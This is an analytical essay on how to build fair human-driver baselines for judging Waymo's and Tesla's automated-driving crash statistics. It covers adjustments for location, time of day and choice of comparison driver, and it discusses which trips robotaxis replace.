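Waymo had 64 crashes, while people driving the same number of miles in each city would have had about 192, a ratio of 0.33. The crude ratio, which ignores the mix of cities, was 0.32. The mix barely mattered, partly by luck, because two differences nearly cancelled out. Waymo drove 56% of its miles in Phoenix, where the recorded human crash rate is highest, compared with 43% for people. It also drove 32% of its miles in San Francisco, where the recorded human rate is lowest, compared with 12% for people.

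Dividing the data by year as well as by region raises the expected number of crashes to about 206 and lowers the ratio to 0.31. Most of that change comes from a suspicious drop in Phoenix's estimated mileage in 2024, which raised the human crash rate in the place and year where Waymo drove most. San Francisco's estimate rose that year, from 8.2 to 10.5 billion miles. Using the 2023 human rates for both regions in 2024 gives 194 expected crashes and brings the ratio back to 0.33. These ratios are all well inside the confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

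Direct standardization to the human miles also gives 0.32, but this estimate is less reliable. Los Angeles has 41% of the human miles and only six of Waymo's crashes, so those six crashes account for more than a third of Waymo's standardized rate.

None of this controls for where and when each group drove within a region. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. None of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, compared with 20% of the human ones. Waymo also had a larger share of its crashes in the dark, 41% compared with 27%. Teoh and colleagues warn that these percentages do not show who is likelier to crash in the dark or on slow streets, because nobody had mileage by speed limit or lighting for either group. The percentages do suggest that Waymo's cars were driving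 in different conditions from the average car in the region.

### Roads, cities and kinds of vehicle

Road type is the best-measured of these differences. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) calculated human crash rates for passenger vehicles in five American urban areas, using police reports and mileage from 2023. They divided the roads into freeways, which have ramps and no intersections, and surface streets, which are all other roads. The rate of injury crashes was 1.7 to 2.8 times as high on surface streets as on freeways, and the rate of fatal crashes was 1.2 to 5.3 times as high.

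A baseline that mixes freeways and surface streets therefore makes a freeway fleet look too good and a fleet that stays on surface streets, as Waymo's did through 2024, look too bad. The national rate that Missy Cummings used for her fourfold estimate left out interstates but kept other freeways, so this error made Waymo look worse, in addition to the errors in units and reporting.

Location can matter as much as road type. Freeway injury crashes were nearly 3.5 times as frequent per mile in Atlanta as in Phoenix. Differences in how states record injuries may explain some of that gap, but airbags deploy much the same way everywhere, and the rate of freeway crashes with an airbag deployment still differed by a factor of 2.9. Human drivers were in 5 fatal freeway crashes per billion miles in Phoenix and 14 in Atlanta. If an automated fleet in Phoenix matched Atlanta's rate, it would be in fatal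 crashes nearly three times as often as Phoenix's human drivers, but it would look average when compared with Atlanta's baseline.

A newer Waymo study of the 50 most populous urban areas found even wider gaps. Drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston (Awan, 2026, *Waymo research*). The national average overstates the danger in Boston about threefold and understates it in Memphis by the same factor. Either error is large enough to create or erase an effect of the size IIHS reported for Waymo.

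The kind of vehicle matters much less. Including heavy trucks and motorcycles with passenger vehicles lowers the national human crash rate by about 5%, according to Scanlon and colleagues. IIHS included all vehicle types in its human data because the federal mileage tables do not separate vehicle types by region. This probably made Waymo's record look worse by a few percentage points at most.

Waymo now drives on freeways without a human driver, but it still compares its record with a baseline for surface streets only. It describes its freeway miles as limited and plans to report the two road types separately once it has enough miles for a statistical test. Waymo breaks down its headline total of 271.3 million miles by city but not by road type, so it is unclear whether the denominator includes some freeway miles. If it does, the baseline is too high for the freeway miles.

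A rough calculation, assuming surface streets have 2.8 times the injury-crash rate of freeways (the top of the range above), gives a sense of the error. The 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 81% if a tenth of the miles were on freeways, and to about 73% if half were. Waymo calls the freeway share limited, so the error is probably small for now, but it will grow as that share rises unless the company separates freeway miles from surface-street miles.

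### Reweighting neighborhood by neighborhood

Dense downtown streets and quiet suburbs can lie in the same county and have the same type of road. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, extended indirect standardization to small areas within Maricopa County (Phoenix), San Francisco and Los Angeles counties. All five of the researchers work for Waymo. Their method has five steps:

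1. Take the police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets in 2022 and find where each happened. Where a California record had no coordinates, the researchers looked up the named roads with Google's mapping service.
2. Lay a grid over the county. The cells average 1.27 square kilometers, or about half a square mile.
3. Estimate how many miles people drive in each cell, using federal traffic estimates for each stretch of road multiplied by its length. Scale the results so that they add up to the county's known total for passenger vehicles.
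4. Divide crashed vehicles by miles to get a human crash rate for every cell.
5. Average the cell rates, giving each cell a weight equal to the miles Waymo drove there. Waymo's miles came from its own location records, 21.9 million of them through June 2024.

The result is the crash rate people would have had if they had spread their driving over the county as Waymo did. This is equivalent to weighting each human crash by Waymo's share of miles in the cell where it happened, divided by the human share. If a cell holds 2% of Waymo's miles and 0.5% of human miles, every human crash there counts four times.

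Reweighting raised the human rate from 5.86 to 8.08 crashed vehicles per million miles in San Francisco and from 4.31 to 4.91 in Maricopa County. The table gives the mix factor, which is the reweighted rate divided by the plain county rate.

| Outcome | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployment | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
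| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

Most of the factors are above 1, so Waymo was driving in places where people crash more than average. In San Francisco, a ratio of 0.50 against the plain county rate would become 0.36 against the reweighted one. The factor also depends on the outcome. In Los Angeles, Waymo's neighborhoods had a third more injury crashes per mile than the county as a whole but no higher a rate of serious ones, perhaps because busy streets produce many collisions at low speeds. A correction for minor crashes therefore can't be applied to deaths. The human data on deaths are too sparse to show a clear difference in any of the three counties.

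The researchers call the baseline dynamic because the factor changed as the service grew. Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in and around the Sunset, a southwestern neighborhood where people crash less than the city average. The factor was then below 1, so an ordinary county baseline would have made Waymo look better than it was. Waymo later expanded into the busy northeast, and a December 2025 paper by Scanlon and colleagues on building scientific consensus put the expected human crash rate after the commercial launch at more than 30% above the county's. The factor also rose in Phoenix, from 1.01 for Waymo's older Chrysler minivans, which stayed in the suburb of Chandler, to 1.14 for the Jaguars that replaced them, which drove in downtown Phoenix and Scottsdale.

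So omitting the location correction favored Waymo in San Francisco in early 2023 and counted against it a year later. Companies tend to start where driving is easy, so the omission is most likely to hide bad driving when a comparison uses a new fleet's first miles.

Waymo's employees devised the correction and it mostly helps Waymo, which is a reason to examine it carefully but not to dismiss it. The method is ordinary indirect standardization. Waymo publishes the human crashes, the human miles and its own miles for each cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, though they have to rely on Waymo's count of its own miles.

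### Night driving

Robotaxis also drive at different times of day than private cars. Chen and colleagues compared when Waymo drove in San Francisco with a county estimate of when people drove there in 2016. The last column shows the rate of police-reported crashes per mile relative to the all-day average.

| Hours | Share of Waymo's miles | Share of human miles | Relative human crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
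| 3 a.m. to 6 a.m. | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 a.m. to 9 a.m. | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
| 9 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 p.m. to 3 a.m. | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

Weighting the human crash rates by the times of day when Waymo drives raises the expected rate of police-reported crashes by 7%. The increase is 5% for injury crashes, 16% for airbag deployments and 12% for serious injuries or deaths. These corrections are smaller than those for location, but the time bands are wide and may hide part of the effect. The last band, for example, includes both the drive home from dinner and the hour after bars close.

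Waymo has since studied narrower time bands, using data from 127 million driverless miles through September 2025. *Do time of day and day of week matter* found that human crash rates between midnight and 3:59 a.m. were 2.00 to 4.82 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.67 to 6.23 times on weekends. People do about 1.5% of their driving in those hours, and Awan reports that Waymo does about four times that share. If the human crash rate in those hours is two to six times the average, a fleet that drives 6% of its miles then would be expected to have about 5% to 23% more crashes than a daytime-heavy baseline predicts.

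On its public safety page, Waymo corrects the baseline for location but not for time of day, because the federal mileage data are annual averages. If correcting for time of day raised the injury-crash baseline by 5% everywhere, as it did in San Francisco, the 82% reduction would become about 83%.

How much of the night-time risk the human baseline should include depends on the claim being tested. Waymo (2026) attributes the late-night surge in fatal crashes to fatigue, darkness and impaired driving. Darkness and other people's drinking would endanger anyone on the road at 2 a.m., but a driver's own drinking is part of how that person drives. Matching by hour is therefore right for measuring how Waymo did against the people actually on the road. It overcorrects when the claim is that the software drives more skillfully than a competent person would, because the 2 a.m. baseline contains more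 drunk and exhausted drivers than the noon one.

Waymo's fleet had 359 fewer injury crashes than expected from a baseline matched for place, hour and day of the week, and 53% of that difference (189 crashes) came between 8 p.m. and 3:59 a.m. But Waymo's rates of injury crashes and airbag deployments were significantly lower in every period the researchers examined, so late-night drunk driving cannot account for the whole difference.

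### What the corrections leave out

All these corrections divide by human mileage, and the mileage data are poor. States count traffic on a sample of roads for limited periods and extrapolate. The road-by-road federal data leave out many local streets, and California fills the gap with a model based on fuel consumption. Scanlon and colleagues did not study the bias or variance from this sampling, but they recommend that others do.

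Chen and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of 1.35 to 1.41 for San Francisco's factor of 1.38. They resampled the crashes but treated the miles as exactly known, so the interval does not account for errors in the mileage. The missing local streets may also bias the factor. Residential cells would appear to have fewer miles than they do, which would inflate their crash rates, and the scaling in step 3 would then spread the missing miles over busier cells. Because Waymo drives more in commercial areas, this error probably sets its baseline too low, which makes its record look slightly worse than it should.

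IIHS faced a different mismatch, because its San Francisco region is much larger than the area Waymo served. Teoh and colleagues say they used the whole region because people drive throughout it, its boundaries are easy to define, and working at the county level would have required assumptions about how different mileage tables fit together. This choice may make a large difference to the human crash rate. For 2022, IIHS has a rate of 2.55 crashed vehicles per million miles in the region, while Chen and colleagues have 5.86 for San Francisco County alone.

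Substituting the county figure in the table raises the total of expected crashes from 192 to about 247 and lowers Waymo's overall ratio from 0.33 to 0.26. Using the reweighted figures for both San Francisco (8.08) and Phoenix (4.91) lowers it to 0.22. These numbers indicate only the direction of the effect, because the two studies used different mileage sources and different methods of placing crashes that lacked coordinates, and either difference could explain part of the wide gap between their figures. Still, the comparison suggests that the uncontrolled mix within regions made Waymo's advantage in the IIHS study look smaller than it was.

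Even a fine grid cannot account for some factors. A single cell can contain both a six-lane arterial and the quiet street behind it, and nobody knows how people divide their miles between the two. Waymo suspends service in heavy fog, heavy rain and blowing sand, so a human baseline includes some weather that the fleet avoided. Chen and colleagues note that such weather is rare in these cities and that no human mileage data exist to correct for it. They also corrected for place and time separately. Multiplying San Francisco's two corrections, 1.38 and 1.07, gives 1.48, but this combined figure is valid only if the dangerous neighborhoods are equally dangerous at all hours, and a nightlife district probably is not. The newer Waymo study corrects for place and time together.

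Coarse strata usually make the correction too small, because the reweighted rate moves toward the plain county average as the cells or time bands get larger. Where the correction factor is above 1, as in most of the comparisons here, a finer grid would probably raise it further, although an unmeasured variable such as weather could lower it.

### Drivers who drive little

People who drive few miles a year tend to have more crashes per mile than people who drive many. Road-safety researchers call this low-mileage bias, and it became well known through research on older drivers, who can look dangerous per mile partly because they drive so little. Frequent drivers may have fewer crashes per mile because they do more of their driving on freeways and get more practice, and people who feel unsafe at the wheel may choose to drive less. Survey errors can produce the same pattern, since anyone who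 underestimates their mileage will appear to have a higher crash rate than they do.

Suppose one person drives 5,000 miles a year at 8 crashes per million miles, and another drives 20,000 at 3 per million. The frequent driver averages more crashes a year, 0.06 against 0.04, but has a much lower rate per mile. Pooling the two gives 0.10 crashes in 25,000 miles, or 4 per million. A human baseline made from total crashes and total miles is also weighted by mileage, so it mostly reflects the people who drive most.

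A fleet with 3.5 crashes per million miles would be 12.5% below this pooled baseline, 17% above the frequent driver's rate, and 56% below the occasional driver's. Which comparison matters depends on whom the robotaxi replaces. If its passengers are city residents who seldom drive, the pooled baseline understates the benefit of having them ride instead of drive. If it replaces ride-hailing drivers, who cover long distances every year, the pooled baseline may overstate the benefit.

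The police and traffic data behind the Waymo comparisons do not record drivers' annual mileage, so none of the studies corrects for it directly. Matching by road type already removes the part of the bias that comes from frequent drivers' use of freeways. Applying a published adjustment for annual mileage to a surface-street baseline would therefore correct for freeway use twice.

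## Which human drivers form the baseline

After matching roads and hours, researchers still have to decide which human drivers to compare with the automated system, and they use different baselines to answer different questions. Leaving out people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone lowers the human crash rate and makes any automated system look worse by comparison.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Where the data come from |
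|---|---|---|
| All drivers as they are | Does the fleet crash less than the traffic around it? | Police reports and mileage estimates |
| Sober, rested, attentive drivers | Does it crash less than people who drive as they should? | Cameras in volunteers' cars |
| A simulated attentive driver | In an emergency, does it react better than an alert person? | Reconstructed crashes |
| Ride-hail drivers | Does it crash less than people doing the same job? | Fleets fitted with sensors |
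| Drivers of newer cars | Is it still better when the human has a modern car too? | Insurance claims |
| The "careful and competent" driver | Did it drive as the law expects a person to? | Legal judgment or a fixed formula |

### Why the average driver is not the typical one

Suppose people have 1 crash per million miles on 90% of their miles and 10 per million on the other 10%. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, and more than half of all crashes happen on the riskier 10% of miles. An automated system with a rate of 1.5 beats that average, and crashes would fall by 21% if it took over all driving. But if it took over only the safer 90% of miles, crashes on those miles would rise by 50%.

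The example is about miles rather than people because the same person can drive sober to a party and drunk on the way home. But some groups of people do crash much more than others. Tefft (2017), in *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries and Deaths in Relation to Driver Age*, found that Americans aged 16 and 17 had about 14 police-reported crashes per million miles, compared with 2.4 for drivers in their sixties.

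Differences between individuals are harder to measure. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) cites SHRP 2, a US study that put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars. Its 3,546 participants had 1,148 crashes, so at least 68% of them had none. If everyone had carried the same risk, chance alone would have left about 72% without a crash, so the high crash-free share is not strong evidence that a minority of drivers are riskier than the rest. A clean record over a year or two is weak evidence of how well someone drives.

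Alcohol and speed account for much of the concentration of risk in fatal crashes. According to NHTSA, 30% of US road deaths in 2023 occurred in crashes with a driver over the 0.08% blood alcohol limit, 29% in crashes involving speeding and 8% in crashes involving distraction. These shares overlap, since many drunk drivers also speed, and the distraction share is probably too low because police often cannot tell afterward where a driver was looking. NHTSA estimates that a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.15% is at least 12 times as likely to crash as a sober one, so the tenfold risk in the example is realistic for drunk driving.

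Distraction is the main factor in minor crashes, and drunk driving contributes little. In SHRP 2, drivers were distracted in 68.3% of crashes and in 51.93% of ordinary driving. Distraction only roughly doubles the risk, but it is very common. The gap between average and careful driving therefore depends on crash severity, and it is probably wider for deaths than for minor crashes.

### Goodall's model driver

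Noah Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, used SHRP 2 to estimate a crash rate for people who drive properly. The SHRP 2 analysts had watched video of 905 crashes and of 19,732 short, randomly chosen clips of ordinary driving, and had looked for the same errors and impairments in both. Goodall used "model driving" to mean driving that is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. He worked out its crash rate as follows:

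1. Model driving accounted for 12.3% of the crashes.
2. To find its share of all driving, *b*, he used the known figures for distraction, which doubled the risk compared with model driving. Solving (0.683 ÷ 0.5193) ÷ (0.123 ÷ *b*) = 2 gives *b* = 0.187, so people drove properly less than a fifth of the time.
3. Driving as a whole was therefore 0.187 ÷ 0.123, or about 1.5 times, as risky as model driving.
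4. The overall rate was 20.2 crashes per million miles, weighted to match the ages of American drivers. Dividing by 1.5 gives 13.5, which is 33% lower.

He also calculated what would happen if drivers avoided only one kind of lapse.

| Kind of driving | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| All driving | 20.2 |
| Sober | 20.1 |
| Rested | 20.1 |
| Cautious | 14.8 |
| Attentive | 13.5 |
| Model driving | 13.5 |
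| With a child in the rear seat | 6.7 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from attention and very little from sobriety. The overall rate of 20.2 is nearly ten times the police-reported rate because the cameras also recorded low-speed bumps that did no damage, few of which involve alcohol. Goodall still applies the reduction of about a third to injuries and deaths in his list of possible safety targets. That reduction is probably too small for deaths, because so many involve drinking or speeding.

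Waymo's researchers also object that drivers who put down their phones tend to find other distractions, so removing one bad habit lowers crashes by less than one would expect from the odds. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts based on the rows that remove one lapse at a time. It applies less to the model-driving figure, which comes from driving in which the analysts saw no lapse of any kind.

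A larger weakness is that Goodall did not adjust for road type or time of day, so some of the difference between model driving and all driving may come from where and when the model driving took place. In the last row of the table, people with a child in the back seat crashed half as often as model drivers, even though model drivers were supposed to be doing everything right. Parents may be unusually careful, but they may also make more of their trips by day and on quiet streets.

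His figures still help show how much the choice of baseline could matter. If a group of drivers crashes at a fraction *k* of the average rate, dividing a system's ratio against all drivers by *k* gives its ratio against that group. The IIHS ratio of 0.32 for Waymo becomes 0.32 ÷ 0.67 = 0.48 against the model driver, so a 68% advantage shrinks to 52%. Against drivers with a child in the back, the ratio becomes 0.96, which is almost no advantage. Both conversions are rough because they take differences in crash rates from a count that included many tiny bumps and apply them to crashes that people would report to the police.

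### An attentive driver in simulation

Waymo's engineers built a simulated driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict" (Waymo, 2022), instead of estimating a crash rate. It reproduces the response time and the evasive braking or steering of a sober person already looking at the danger.

For *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. They then simulated the crashes with Waymo's software in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, leaving out cases in which that driver's car was hit from behind. In 16 of the remaining simulations, the Waymo car got into a conflict, meaning it had to brake or swerve urgently. The researchers ran those 16 again with NIEON in control.

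Waymo's software avoided 12 of the 16 crashes, and the NIEON model avoided 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON. A difference of two crashes out of 16 is slim evidence, although the injury risk was also lower with the software than with NIEON in every case. Waymo's employees designed NIEON, the simulations and the software being tested.

The comparison also covers only half of safe driving:

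crash rate = conflicts per mile × share of conflicts that end in a crash

NIEON starts each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software chose, so the number of conflicts is the same for both by design. Waymo's software crashed in 25% of them and NIEON in 37.5%. A person with NIEON's reflexes who got into a third fewer conflicts than the software would crash as often as the software. Scanlon and colleagues state this limit and describe the model as a tool for evaluating collision avoidance only.

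A January 2026 crash shows why the limit matters. A Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That estimate may well be right for a person who was already driving at 17 mph when the child appeared.

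Phil Koopman, a longtime researcher on self-driving car safety, asks whether 17 mph was a sensible speed. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) reports his view that a careful and competent driver would have seen the double-parked cars, the crossing guard and the children on the sidewalks, and slowed down before any child ran into the road. The car did well compared with an attentive driver's reflexes, but it may have fallen short of a careful driver's judgment.

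### The careful and competent driver in law

Koopman's phrase has a history in British law, where courts judge dangerous and careless driving by what they would expect of a "competent and careful" driver. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. In the worked example, the system at 1.5 could make the roads safer overall and still be less safe than the careful driver. Parliament did not specify a crash rate for careful and competent drivers, so somebody has to decide who qualifies and find out how often they crash.

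UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on highways, defines its model human driver in numbers. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize that another car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 km/h (37 mph), the car travels about 19 meters before the brakes come on. If this driver could have avoided the collision, the automated system must avoid it too.

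A manufacturer can test a system against that formula before selling any cars, but can't test it in advance against a judgment about carefulness made after the fact. However, Scanlon and colleagues point out that people's response times depend on how a situation unfolds, and that it is often unclear when to start measuring them. Waymo's model therefore lets the response time vary. The UN formula also shares NIEON's main limitation, since it tests emergency braking but not the caution that prevents emergencies.

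### Ride-hail and bus drivers

Human ride-hail drivers do nearly the same work as a robotaxi, including downtown trips, late hours and stops at busy curbs. In 2023 the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) published a crash rate for these drivers, with support from General Motors and Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, which has since closed. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that public data on crashes and mileage were too coarse to supply such a rate, so researchers led by Carol Flannagan measured both directly.

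Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* covered 5.6 million miles driven in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018, mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Michigan had a large fleet with simpler instruments, and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had a small one with more precise instruments. Some cars belonged to both fleets, so Cruise developed a statistical model that used the overlap to estimate how many crashes each method had missed. The result was 64.9 crashes per million miles, the rate against which Waymo compared so favorably in San Francisco.

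Only 66 of the crashes carried what Cruise calls a meaningful risk of injury, a category that begins at roughly 5 mph. They amount to 11.8 per million miles, less than a fifth of the overall rate. Kusano and colleagues estimated 10.5 for all San Francisco drivers by scaling up police reports. The definitions differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but their closeness suggests that the high overall rate mostly reflects light contacts missing from other sources rather than unusually bad driving by ride-hail drivers.

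Cruise then halved the 64.9 to get a rate for crashes in which the human driver was mainly responsible, reasoning that most crashes involve two vehicles and that one party is usually to blame. The one-half share is an assumption, and in the part of the sample that Cruise checked, the ride-hail drivers were responsible for slightly more than half of the crashes. Counting only crashes for which the driver was to blame also leaves out an important part of good driving, which is noticing other people's mistakes in time to avoid a crash.

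Professional drivers do not always have lower crash rates than other drivers. Goodall considers city buses the best comparison for automated vehicles among other forms of transport, because bus drivers are trained and specially licensed and the buses are regularly inspected. Yet buses have 4.1 crashes per million miles, compared with 2.1 for passenger cars. Buses do have a lower rate per hour, with 47 crashes per million hours compared with 59 for cars. They average only 11 mph, mostly on crowded streets, so they cover few miles in each hour of risky driving.

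Bus passengers die at about one-twentieth the rate of car occupants per mile traveled, but buses kill twice as many people outside the vehicle as cars do per mile driven. "As safe as a professional" could therefore be an easier or a harder standard than "as safe as the average driver", depending on the profession, the unit of measurement and which victims are counted.

### Drivers of newer cars

A robotaxi is usually a new car with modern brakes and sensors, while the human baseline includes vehicles of every age. Some of the robotaxi's advantage might therefore come from the car rather than the driving system. Many newer cars brake automatically when a collision is imminent, and robotaxis will increasingly share the road with them.

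Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo's researchers to count liability claims, in which another person seeks compensation for damage or injury. This excludes crashes without such a claim from both groups, so the measure leans toward crashes that the insured driver helped cause. The advantages of insurance data, according to Scanlon and colleagues, are that insurers have settled reporting practices and hear about more crashes than the police do. The main disadvantage is that insurers seldom measure mileage directly and have to estimate it from other sources.

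Swiss Re's first study compared 3.8 million driverless Waymo miles with a human baseline of more than 600,000 claims over an estimated 125 billion miles, matched to Waymo by zip code. The follow-up, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024), covered 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 9 property damage claims, compared with about 78 expected for human drivers, and 2 bodily injury claims, compared with about 26.

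| Human baseline | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All insured vehicles | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

These percentages imply that drivers of the newer vehicles had roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims per mile than drivers in general. Part of that difference may come from who buys new cars rather than from the cars themselves. Waymo's advantage is nearly as large against the stricter baseline, so newer cars probably don't explain much of it. Two injury claims are too few to estimate the size of the reduction precisely, but the true injury claim rate would have to be several times higher than the observed one to bring Waymo close to either baseline.

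An injured person may be quicker to file a liability claim against a wealthy technology company than against a private motorist, which would make Waymo look worse than it is. But claims can take a long time to arrive, so a recent fleet may look better than it is unless the researchers allow for the delay.

### How high the standard should be

The argument for comparing automated systems with all drivers is that these are the drivers actually on the road. When IIHS published the 68% figure, its president, David Harkey, noted that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". Excluding such drivers from the baseline would leave out much of the harm that automation might prevent. Waymo's researchers call the stricter baselines "secondary" to the comparison with existing traffic, though Scanlon and colleagues accept that people expect an automated system to do at least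 as well as an unimpaired driver.

Critics reply that the average includes behavior nobody would accept from a machine. Goodall describes a system that only matches the average driver as statistically somewhere between drunk and sober. He concedes that society tolerates some of this risk, since governments could require alcohol detectors and speed limiters in every car but don't. Still, drunk driving is a crime, and he considers it irresponsible to introduce a vehicle as dangerous as a person who occasionally breaks the law.

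Surveys suggest that the public also wants automated vehicles to be safer than the average human driver. Nees (2019) asked 504 Americans to rank their own driving, and 81% put themselves above the median. The typical respondent wanted an automated vehicle to be about nine percentile points safer than they rated themselves. This preference is hard to turn into a target because few published studies give crash rates by percentile, and no public data set would let researchers work them out. Crashes are also so rare that a driver at the 99th percentile may never have one. In a survey by Liu and colleagues (2019) in Tianjin, China, respondents found automated vehicles tolerable if they were 75% to 80% safer than human drivers. The survey gave them US crash rates that were about a quarter of the real ones, which may have skewed the answers.

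A stricter standard has drawbacks. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that supports driving automation, argues that delaying a system that is safer than average leaves more of the driving to people who may be drunk or exhausted. It also warns that regulators who demand an explanation after every crash could lead companies to avoid crowded streets, where the service is most useful. A standard of "reasonable" care can also become circular if every crash counts as proof that the car should have been more careful.

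The newsletter nevertheless rejects the average as a sufficient standard. If the argument from delay were the only consideration, regulators would have to approve any system that beat the average, however it behaved around children. As a compromise, the newsletter proposes firm rules for places where the danger is obvious in advance, such as school zones and construction sites. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose what the car perceived and how it responded. That seems sensible, because regulators need the rate for all drivers to decide whether a fleet reduces harm, but an investigator needs a standard of careful driving to judge whether a car should have slowed down outside a school.

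The choice of baseline matters most for systems only slightly better than average. A system less than 33% better than all drivers would be worse than Goodall's model driver. Waymo's published advantage holds against most of the stricter baselines, though it is much smaller against some of them. This may not be true of other companies' systems.

### Whose trips the robotaxis replace

Robotaxis prevent crashes only when they replace more dangerous travel. In the worked example, the system with 1.5 crashes per million miles prevents 8.5 crashes for every million of the most dangerous miles it replaces and adds 0.5 for every million ordinary miles. It therefore reduces crashes overall if more than one in 18 of the miles it replaces (about 6%) are dangerous ones. A service that mostly carried people home from bars could prevent many more crashes than its average crash rate suggests, while one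 that mostly carried sober commuters could cause more crashes than it prevented.

The best evidence on what such rides replace comes from ride-hailing with human drivers. Researchers at the University of California, Davis surveyed riders in California in 2018 and 2019. According to Streetsblog's *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* (2024), 47% of trips replaced transit, carpooling, walking or cycling, and almost 6% would not have happened otherwise. The remaining 47% or so presumably replaced trips by private car or taxi.

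Robotaxis may attract trips that people would not otherwise have taken by ride-hailing. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) followed 268 Uber customers who started using Waymo in the second half of 2025. Their Uber trips fell by 13.8% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, close to the 13.2% fall among customers in the same cities who never tried Waymo. Their total rides, including those with Waymo, rose by 11%. Many of the Waymo rides therefore seem not to have replaced ride-hailing trips, but the receipts do not show whether the customers would otherwise have driven, taken a bus or stayed at home. These customers were also unusually heavy users who had chosen to try Waymo. In Los Angeles County, the alternative may often be a private car, since 91% of the people in a survey reported by LAist travel in one.

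Robotaxis also drive many miles without passengers, and those miles don't replace anyone's trip. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) found that passengers were aboard for 53.6% of the miles in California's commercial robotaxi service, or about 1.9 miles driven for each mile with a passenger. Human ride-hail drivers also travel empty between fares, though Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty.

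Combining these figures gives a pessimistic estimate. If only 47% of passenger miles would otherwise have been human-driven car miles, robotaxis drive about 4 miles for each human mile they remove. At the IIHS ratio of 0.32, police-reportable crash involvements would then rise by about 27%. Injury crashes, for which IIHS found an 81% lower rate, would still fall by about a quarter. The true effect is probably better, because longer ride-hail trips were less likely to replace walking, cycling or transit, so cars account for a larger share of the miles replaced than of the trips replaced. Some of the carpools would also have put a car on the road anyway. If every robotaxi ride replaced a human ride-hail trip with as much empty driving, police-reportable crash involvements would fall by the full 68%.

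For passengers who switch from a bus to a robotaxi, the robotaxi would be as safe as the bus only if its occupant death rate were about 95% lower than that of human-driven cars, by Goodall's figures.

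## Driver assistance and drivers who choose when to use it

A robotaxi company decides where its cars drive, but the owner of a car with driver assistance decides mile by mile whether to switch the system on. The owner also supervises the system, so the crash record reflects how the two perform together, on miles the owner chose and usually in a car that is newer and more expensive than average. Most public statistics on these systems come from Tesla.

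Selective use can make a system that has no effect on safety look much safer than driving without it. Suppose people drive 90 million easy miles, with 1 crash per million, and 10 million hard ones (snow, roadworks, awkward merges), with 6 per million. They switch the system on for 60 million of the easy miles, and the crash rate on those miles stays the same. With the system on, there are 60 crashes in 60 million miles, or 1 per million. The 40 million miles driven by hand have 90 crashes, or 2.25 per million, so the system appears to prevent 56% of crashes.

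The crash rate of a supervised system does not measure how safe the system would be on its own, because it also depends on how often drivers catch its mistakes. Suppose a system would crash every 100,000 miles if left alone, and drivers prevent 49 of every 50 of those crashes. It then crashes once every 5 million miles. Now suppose an update improves the system so that it would crash only every 500,000 miles if left alone, but drivers come to trust it and prevent only four of every five crashes. The crash rate doubles, to one every 2.5 million miles.

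### The 40% claim for Autosteer

Autosteer is the steering feature of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system. NHTSA opened an investigation after a fatal crash involving Autopilot in Florida in May 2016. In January 2017, it reported that the rate of crashes that set off an airbag in Teslas had dropped by almost 40% after Autosteer was installed. Claims Journal (2017) called the data a "perfect before-and-after comparison" because many owners added the software after buying the car.

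NHTSA counted all miles before and after Autosteer was installed, whether or not it was on, so drivers could not bias the result by choosing when to use it. But the calculation required each car's mileage at installation, which NHTSA did not have for most cars.

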